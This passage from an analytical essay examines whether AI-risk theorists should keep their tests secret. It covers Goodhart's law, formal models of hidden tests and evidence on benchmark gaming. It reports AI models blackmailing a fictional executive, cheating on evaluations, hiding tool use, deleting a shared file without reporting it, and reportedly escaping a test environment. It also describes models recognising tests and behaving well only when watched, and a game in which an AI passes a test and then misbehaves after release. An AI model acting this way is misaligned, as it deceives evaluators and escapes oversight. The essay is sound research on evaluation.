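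Outsiders can check part of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the published benchmark analysis, which estimates a 1.9-times speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, whose scores outsiders can't reproduce. They also can't examine METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report.

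An earlier document shows that withheld details can change how readers understand a conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public sentence was defensible but misleading, and outsiders learned this only because METR had seen both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

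The redactions may have protected useful details about Anthropic's training, but not the general idea that AI can speed up AI research. Several laboratories were already building automated researchers, and if rivals needed a demonstration that this works, the published conclusion provided one. This was like withholding the graphite measurement while confirming that a reactor was possible.

#### The cryptography statement

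On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies promptly reported them to the US government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not naming the affected algorithms or publishing their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

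Withholding is easier to justify here than in most cases, because people can act on the conclusion without the details. The US government had already approved post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, and according to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect them. Anyone running a vulnerable system can switch to those standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Both companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. By contrast, when details of a theory of AI risk are withheld, they may be the part a critic needs to test.

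The secret may also be short-lived. If two companies found these weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same, and the statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs". The statement also narrows the search for such a company by ruling out the post-quantum standards and indicating that the flaws are in the mathematics, not in faulty software. Withholding the details still gives defenders time to switch before attackers can work out the flaws.

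Outsiders could check little. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Everyone else had to rely on officials whose descriptions seemed to differ. The Rupture Brief contrasts two statements issued on the same day. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, three agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The two can be consistent if the danger is serious but will take time to arrive. Either company could prove its claim publicly by breaking a code that independent cryptographers had set as a challenge, but that would reveal which kind of code it could break.

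### What the cases leave out

Historians have records from both sides, including a captured German report with the faulty measurement, so they can say that the graphite secret mattered. A comparable history of AI would need the internal records of rival laboratories. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer failed to find an idea, found it and rejected it, or is secretly using it.

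Successful secrets are hard to count because a withheld idea that no one else finds usually leaves no record. Harmless disclosures are nearly as hard to count, because people rarely write about published ideas that developers ignored. MIRI's release of logical induction is known as an example only because Soares happened to mention it. The cases people remember are therefore mostly dramatic, and a tally of them would not give the odds that the next disclosure will do harm.

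Even with complete records, what would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks good ideas usually occur to several people at about the same time will say that secrecy delayed others by only weeks, and will cite Millidge's experience that supposedly dangerous ideas were often already in print. Someone who thinks good ideas are rare will point to the German physicists who did not correct their graphite measurement in time. Dated manuscripts can at least narrow the disagreement. Historians can measure the delay between Turner's paper of May 1940 and von Weizsäcker's report of July, but they can't make that comparison for dangerous ideas about AI that theorists never wrote down.

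## When announcing a test makes it useless

Carbon absorbed the same number of neutrons whether or not German physicists had the right figure, but a safety test can become less reliable once developers know about it, because they can train their models to pass. The gaming argument for secrecy depends on this. However, a measure can stop tracking what people care about for several reasons, and secrecy protects against only some of them.

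### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a goal and its proxy measure.

In regressional Goodhart, scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for good luck. Suppose a developer trains 100 models and keeps the one that does best on an honesty test. If real differences in honesty and random noise contribute equally to the scores, the winner's honesty will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score suggests. It will probably still be more honest than most of the others. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure.

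Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system outside the range where anyone checked the measure. In RLHF, people rate fairly ordinary answers, and training can then favour answers unlike any they rated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that learn to score well by giving long, confident, factually wrong answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal Goodhart is hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system is scaled up. A test that worked on models too weak to hide anything could fail in this way on stronger ones.

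Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure, or something connected to it, without improving the goal. If honest models tend to admit uncertainty, a researcher might measure honesty by counting how often a model does so. A developer who trains a model to add "I may be wrong" to every fifth answer will raise the count without making the model more honest.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party whose goals differ from the tester's. For example, a developer in a hurry to release a model could train it on the test questions.

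Only the adversarial form requires someone to know, or perhaps just guess well, what the tester will measure. The causal form requires someone to act on the measure or something close to it. A developer could do this by accident, perhaps by training models to sound modest because customers like modesty. The regressional and extremal forms require only selection. A developer that has never heard of a theorist's secret honesty test will still use its own honesty tests to choose between models. If the secret test has the same flaws as those tests, the chosen models will look more honest on it than they are.

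The harm from selection depends on how badly the measure can be wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or roughly how often very large gaps occur. With a long enough tail, pushing the score higher becomes useless (weak Goodhart) or harmful (strong Goodhart). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the gap and optimizing the measure stays useful. A grading program with a bug that gives full marks to some nonsensical answer has the dangerous kind of gap. Few answers will trigger the bug by chance, but a training process that tries millions of answers will probably find it.

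#### When the AI is the adversary

The adversary can also be the AI taking the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to release a second copy. The AI scores 1 if the second copy is released and does what the AI prefers, and 0 if the evaluator doesn't release it.

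Suppose the evaluator releases the AI only if it behaves well in the test, and the AI scores 1 if it is released and then misbehaves, and 0 otherwise. An AI that can recognize tests behaves well in the test, misbehaves after release, and scores 1 every time. If it can't tell a test from real use, it has to follow the same policy in both. Its best policy is then to behave well at random half the time, which lets it pass the test and misbehave after release in only a quarter of cases.

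Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Publishing a test makes it easier to recognize, because descriptions and sample questions can end up in training data. Keeping the test secret doesn't rule out recognition, because a model can recognize a test it hasn't seen before if tests look different from real use.

### What a pass is worth after gaming

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and that 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones pass a test nobody has prepared for. A safe system is then nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so a pass raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 90%. Now suppose developers train for the test, and the pass rates rise to 95% for safe systems and 70% for unsafe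 ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems at these invented rates.

| | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 450 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 50 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of "safe" | 9 | 1.4 |
| Chance that a system is safe if it passes | 90% | 58% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure, in favour of "unsafe" | 9 | 6 |
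| Chance that a system is unsafe if it fails | 90% | 86% |

Gaming removes most of the reassurance from a pass, but a failure remains nearly as alarming as before. Safe systems seldom fail with or without gaming, so most failures still come from unsafe ones. However, the test now catches only 150 of the 500 unsafe systems, down from 450. Heavier gaming would make a failure weak evidence too. If 90% of unsafe systems passed, a failure would favour "unsafe" by only 2 to 1.

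Under the scoring method from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the test is on average 53% as informative as learning for certain whether the system is safe. Gaming reduces this to about 9%.

In this calculation, once a theorist names the test, a listener who knows about the gaming can discount a pass to 58% and is no worse off than with no test, but one who still trusts the old pass rates will be badly overconfident, at 90%. Keeping the test secret preserves its full value only if someone eventually runs it, which may never happen if the theorist can't test developers' models and has told nobody else what to look for.

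These figures apply most directly to questions about what would reassure the theorist. They can also be applied to a warning sign by treating its absence as a pass and its appearance as a failure. With the same numbers, the sign's appearance would still favour "unsafe" by 6 to 1, but its absence would favour "safe" by only 1.4 to 1.

The gaming argument is weakest when developers don't want to produce the result. No developer would start the war between major powers that the institute asked about just to influence a forecaster, so naming such an event as a crux doesn't change its likelihood ratio.

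### Tests of ability

Questions about timing usually depend on what AI can do, and a model can pass some tests of ability, such as beating the world chess champion, only if it has the ability. If training raises the pass rate on such a test, more models really can do the task. A theorist might say that a proof of some famous open problem would bring their forecast forward. A developer couldn't fake that proof, because a computer can check it.

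A test can be gamed when there is an easier way to pass it than by having the ability it is meant to measure. A model might memorize the answers to a fixed list of questions, or practise so narrowly that it can handle little beyond the test's format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that repeated testing and tuning can fit a model to a test even if the questions never enter its training data.

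A test that covers many tasks should be harder to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a collection of tests as a voter and each model as a candidate, then calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. This measures the effort needed to move a model up a ranking, but it does not measure how much of the new score reflects real ability.

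*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of gaming in published scores by comparing two estimates of models' general capabilities, one from benchmarks on which a leading laboratory had publicly reported at least one result and the other from the remaining benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimized for the reported benchmarks or reported scores selectively. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to name a capability crux. But a developer can train for a benchmark without reporting the score, and training on coding and mathematics could raise scores on both sets of benchmarks, so the comparison could miss a lot of gaming.

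### Formal models of hiding a test

Economists and computer scientists have studied whether an examiner should reveal a test in advance. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about the people taking it.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares an exam to a speed trap. To illustrate with invented dollar figures, suppose police can watch one mile of road in ten and the fine is $100. If they hide, speeding on any mile costs an average of $10. Drivers who would gain $5 a mile from speeding obey the limit everywhere, while drivers who would gain $20 speed everywhere. If the police announce which mile they are watching, both groups slow down there and speed on the other nine. Hiding therefore works better on people who lose little by complying, and announcing works better on people who lose a lot. Lazear concludes that teachers should tell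 pupils who find learning hard exactly what is on the test, and set a vaguer standard for abler ones.

Making an AI honest in every situation is probably hard, so under this model of testing, announcing a test might at least make it honest in the situations the test covers. However, a pupil in the model who learns the announced topic really knows it, so the model leaves out the theorist's main worry, that a developer could pass without improving anything.

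#### Keeping effort balanced

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, turn this into a model in which an employer wants effort on two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. In AI, the employer could be a regulator who wants AI models to be both honest and hard to misuse, and the worker could be a developer who knows which is easier to achieve.

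If the regulator publishes equal rewards for both tasks, the developer works only on the one it finds easier. A higher reward for the harder task would fix this, but the regulator doesn't know which task is harder. Offering a choice between two reward schemes doesn't help either, because each kind of developer will pick the scheme that pays more for the task it finds easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published schemes that reward measured performance proportionally can get both kinds of developer to work on both tasks.

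They propose letting a coin toss decide which task earns more, and not revealing the result until the work is finished. A developer who dislikes risk will then work on both tasks as insurance. In exchange for bearing this risk, the developer needs higher average rewards, so the secrecy has a cost. The published scheme is better if any of three conditions fails:

- The developer knows something about its own costs that the regulator doesn't.
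- The developer dislikes risk enough to insure against the coin toss.
- The regulator needs both tasks done, and can't accept a lot of one in place of the other.

When all three conditions hold, the coin toss can be better than every published scheme, for instance if the developer only slightly prefers one task to the other. A company that can't sell its product until it passes might well be risk-averse enough. A theorist's private opinion carries no reward or penalty, so it gives a developer nothing to insure against. The developer in the model knows both possible reward schemes in advance, and only the outcome of the toss is secret. This gives theorists a reason to publish a list of tests and pick from it at random, but much less reason to keep the list secret.

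#### When hiding a rule hurts the examiner

Secrecy can also lead an examiner to make mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that decides who gets a loan. Applicants can change their figures at some cost, for example by opening more credit cards, and the bank sets its threshold high to allow for this. Good applicants therefore need to know the rule to work out how much to change their figures. When the bank keeps it secret, they have to guess from their friends' results, and some fall just short and are wrongly rejected.

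The researchers define the price of opacity as the error rate with a hidden rule minus the error rate with the same rule made public. They prove that the price is positive if the share of applicants whose decision changes when the rule is hidden is more than twice the public rule's error rate. Suppose the public rule is wrong about 5% of applicants, and hiding it changes the decision for 12%. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points can be corrected mistakes, so at least 7 must be new mistakes. If hiding the rule changes fewer decisions than the threshold, the price can be negative, which means secrecy helps the bank.

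Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding a lender's decision rule from applicants, using 20,222 records from Prosper, a lending website. Compared with publishing the rule, hiding it raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In one case, a borrower who would have qualified with her true figures saw that most of her contacts had been refused, changed her figures, and was refused too.

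This result doesn't apply neatly to a withheld crux, because the bank had already adjusted its threshold for applicants who knew the rule. A theorist who chose a test on the assumption that nobody would prepare for it hasn't made that adjustment. But the result still shows a drawback of silence that the gaming argument leaves out. A developer who sincerely wants to satisfy the theorist may work on the wrong thing and fail a test that it could have passed honestly.

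#### How long a secret lasts

A hidden rule also becomes less secret each time an examiner uses it. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), the advantage of hiding a fixed rule disappeared once applicants had pooled 100 observations. Choosing at random between several rules kept its advantage without secrecy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers an examiner who changes the rule over time while applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules. The worst-case bound on the examiner's mistakes can be many times higher when the current rule is hidden than when it is public, partly because applicants prepare for old rules. If each rule has 90% of the weight of the one that replaced it, this effect alone can multiply the bound by about ten.

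Test-takers who can't see the scoring rule can still learn from their scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies that never see exactly how a benchmark weighs different abilities. Their scores still end up overstating what customers get if the benchmark rewards different things from those customers value, and the companies notice that investing in the benchmark raises scores faster than investing in what customers need.

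Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that secret measures work best when examiners use them once and then replace them. They work badly if people can guess them, or if people don't understand the goal and so can't work toward it. A theorist who waits for the evidence before revealing a crux fits this advice quite well, because developers have no earlier verdicts to learn from.

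Examiners can also reveal part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that this can make decisions more accurate, because qualified applicants can learn enough to pass without unqualified ones learning enough to fake it. A theorist could similarly say "I want evidence that models stay honest when lying would benefit them" and keep the test scenarios private.

### Should safety researchers optimize imperfect measures?

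Some researchers want a public measure so that people will optimize for it. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes one for alignment auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model's goals or behaviour. Researchers would plant flaws in a set of models and measure how often AI agents found them. Auditing researchers would then build tools to raise that number. People who design neural networks or make them run faster already have such numbers. Marks thinks that without one, newcomers struggle to know what to work on, and it is hard to tell which lines of research are making progress.

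Richard Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for testable predictions in 2021, objected in the comments. He thinks bad measures are worse than none because they mislead people, and he wants junior researchers to understand misalignment, "not to optimize on proxies that someone else has designed". He also argued that it is very hard to predict which problems a major advance will solve. He thinks predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory.

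Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but replied that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad. Ryan Greenblatt broadly liked the proposal but had a more specific worry. Today's models are poor at concealing secret aims, so auditors can often expose a planted flaw just by testing how the model behaves. He doesn't expect that to work on the systems that worry him most. This failure to carry over would be extremal Goodhart, and it would happen even if every researcher were honestly trying to improve the tools.

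Marks also gave a rough idea of how much work a good test takes. One carefully built model with a hidden objective took 8 to 12 person-months, and he guessed that another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3. If one researcher can build a replacement in a few months, good tests are not very scarce, and researchers can use one up in public without losing much. The estimate is for models that test auditing tools, though, and a convincing test of whether a powerful AI is safe could be far harder to replace.

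#### Better systems, weaker evidence

Training for an imperfect test can make systems safer even as it ruins the test. How much safer depends on how far the improvement spreads beyond the tested items. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) gives the expected performance of a laboratory that responds to a benchmark as Mv, where v lists the weights the designer gives to each item and the matrix M records how far the same work improves different items together. If training a model to admit failed coding tasks also makes it more honest about medicine, the entry linking those two items is large, and testing one improves both. If the entry is zero, testing one improves only that item.

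Suppose the improvement spreads widely, and training for the test in the earlier example raises the share of safe systems from 50% to 87%. With the gamed pass rates of 95% and 70%, a system that passes is again about 90% likely to be safe. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the better training, since the pass adds only 3 points. If training had raised the share only to 70%, a system that passed would be about 76% likely to be safe.

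Marks's case for a shared measure is strongest if the share of safe systems really rises, while Ngo's objection is strongest if researchers assume it has risen because the score went up. The score would go up either way, so telling the two apart would require a held-out test that developers could not train or prepare for, and its mistakes would have to differ from those of the public test.

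## What developers and models do with known tests

Anthropic has come close to making that comparison. In 2025 it published a safety test on which many models did badly. Its researchers later trained models on situations much like those in the test, then checked the results with separate audits. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

### Training for a published safety test

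The test gives a model a strong goal in a fictional setting and an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from a company's emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models from several companies blackmailed him. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The exercise achieved this, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite the blackmail among their cases.

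The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic published the test after it had pretrained both models, so neither could have learned about the test during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text.

Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across the three kinds of scenario. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. They were surprised that this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers under added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned more about the ethics of its choice in the new ones. Training on the new transcripts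 lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

A much smaller amount of a different kind of data worked equally well. This data consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act. The table compares the results, with data measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
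|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Although the last two rows look equivalent, the models differed on Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on the audits, while the model trained on advice did best of all the models compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". This is the main premise of the gaming argument, and Anthropic demonstrated it on its own model.

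Anthropic had also trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas of this kind. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training and scored zero on the blackmail test. The blackmail test alone could not have revealed this difference. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are cleaner evidence, because Opus 4.5 is a larger model and Anthropic had changed much else in its training.

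The results also count against a simple version of the gaming argument. Training the model on thousands of examples of the right behaviour barely worked, so gaming this test took some skill. After those two models, Anthropic stopped training on the dilemmas, partly so that it could keep using them as a check. The gaming argument assumes that developers want to pass, but they also want to know whether their models will blackmail a customer, and they can't find that out from a test they have trained the models to pass.

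The 1% rate may make the advice data look slightly better than it is. The researchers compared many versions of their data by their scores on the dilemmas, so the test influenced the training even though the training data contained none of the test's scenarios. One version, which skipped the step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), had a rate of 19%. The audits are therefore better evidence for the advice data than the test is.

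Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The 19% is not directly comparable to the 1% for advice, because this training started with a model at an earlier stage.

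### When the improvement spreads

Training models to do better on public safety tests can also improve their results on tests they weren't trained for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that raised a model's scores on several public benchmarks at once without harming its general abilities. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they had not optimized for and in simulated conversations that tested for bad behaviour. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the best agents.

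This training carried over when practice on the blackmail dilemmas did not, perhaps partly because raising several scores at once leaves less room for a trick that works on only one of them. The failures it targeted were also narrower. A jailbreak in one benchmark probably resembles a jailbreak in another, but the blackmail test stood for a broad weakness that could appear in very different forms. Kutasov and colleagues similarly think that training directly on the problem is sensible for something like a single jailbreak, but that for the blackmail test it would probably treat the symptom without fixing the cause.

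Researchers at Anthropic are still not confident that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Practice, leakage and recognition

A published test can give a misleading score in at least three ways. A developer may train for it on purpose, as Anthropic did with the dilemmas. The questions and answers may get into training data by accident. Or a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. New questions solve the problem of leakage. They solve the problem of deliberate training only if the developer hasn't trained the model on the same type of question, and they don't help if the model can recognize tests in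 general.

Developers can also raise a score without training on the test, by trying many versions of a model and publishing the best result. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

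To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which finished 17 points apart. If a gap of that size is typical, a company that picked the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 30 points by luck. The researchers also tested the effect of training on Arena conversations. When these made up 70% of a model's training mix, its win rate on a related automatic test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve.

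The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, and that they wanted developers to find the versions people preferred. They also objected that the automatic test involved no human voters. Still, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in April 2025, while the public version later ranked 32nd. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants but denied training on test sets. Both statements can be true, because a company can tailor a model to voters' tastes without seeing any test questions in advance.

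### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. For more than a year, developers quoted their scores on it in nearly every major announcement. But the problems and their solutions were on GitHub, which developers use for training data. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other companies to do the same. It had found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory, which was inflating scores. It had also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't reliably solve, and judged that 59% of them had faulty checks that could reject correct answers, which was lowering scores.

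It is harder to say how much leakage raised the scores. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a problem's description, not the code, and asked which file needed fixing. Models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may arise because the benchmark's projects are famous, and models would have known them well even without the benchmark.

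A model that can search the internet may also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Estimates of how often models cheat vary widely. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, though it warned that its tools could miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity challenges by 22 models and found much more cheating. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Warnings and threats of failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

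A model can game a test even if its developer doesn't want it to. In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

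#### Scores that held up

Some famous benchmarks held up better under years of public use than critics expected. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school problems that nearly every developer used. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the old ones tended to drop further, which suggests that the old problems had leaked into training data. Many leading models showed hardly any drop. Recht and colleagues (2019) had earlier collected new photographs to match ImageNet, an image-recognition test set that researchers had used for about a decade. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models' ranking barely changed.

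Both cases involve abilities, and practicing for a test of an ability tends to build at least some of that ability. The ImageNet result also suggests that overusing a test distorts some cruxes more than others. An inflated score could badly mislead a theorist who says "I would change my mind at 90%", but one who asks whether this year's models are better than last year's would mostly get the right answer.

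### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness has grown in recent models. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets that influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company saw strong signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good audit result.

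*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum user's report of a small experiment, gives one estimate of the size of the effect. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempts models to cheat, but in 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If Fable 5.2 reduced its cheating this much whenever it recognised a test, a test it always recognised would show about a fifth of its true rate of cheating. The experiment covers a single environment, and its author calls the work very tentative.

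Telling a model about a test may also change how it interprets its instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had to show its own chess ability but had access to a chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, Astra used the program in none of five games. Vague wording caused at least part of the apparent cheating, although a model that considered the program allowed might have been expected to mention using it.

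Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested. Lindsey reports that this method is getting less reliable because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore recognize a test without revealing this in its written reasoning.

### A private test with public scores

Evaluators can publish scores without publishing the questions. Gray Swan, a security start-up, does this for 17 safety benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%.

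Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but outsiders know roughly what they involve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that they cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task while technically completing it, and crossing a boundary. In one public example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it.

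The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. Small gaps near the top mean little, because a model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Gray Swan tested these models before it had published any rankings, so no developer could have trained a model to rank higher. But developers did know about reward hacking in general and had been working on it for some time. The low scores may therefore reflect training that made models more honest, training against the kinds of traps evaluators tend to set, or both.

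Other tests don't settle the question. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, while InternetUA reports that Gray Swan gave both models 4.1%. In September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier relative of Gray Swan's top scorer, attempted unauthorized attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. OpenAI may have fixed the problem since then. A model could also be scrupulous about ordinary office tasks and reckless in a hacking exercise.

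#### How to spot gaming in later editions

Developers have a reason to care about the rankings now that they are public and the press has covered them. The best way to check whether improvements carry over to unfamiliar scenarios would be for Gray Swan to write new ones and run both sets on models from before and after the launch. For example, the older models might cheat in 20% of runs on both sets, while the newer models cheat in 2% of runs on the old scenarios and 12% on the new ones. The newer models would be better, but 10 of the 18 points of improvement on the old scenarios would not carry over to the new ones. Testing the older models on both sets would show whether the new scenarios are simply harder.

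Private scenarios can leak when evaluators use them. To test a closed model, an outside evaluator usually has to send each scenario's text to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle keep it and train on it. Gray Swan could hold some scenarios back until a later edition. It could also compare scores on the file-deletion scenario, which is now public, with scores on similar ones that it has never described.

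Behaviour in real use is another check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because its scenarios are built to tempt the model, but the trends would be. If scores on the tracker kept improving for two years while agents misled their users as often as before, the improvement would probably be limited to the test.

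### From famous tests to one theorist's crux

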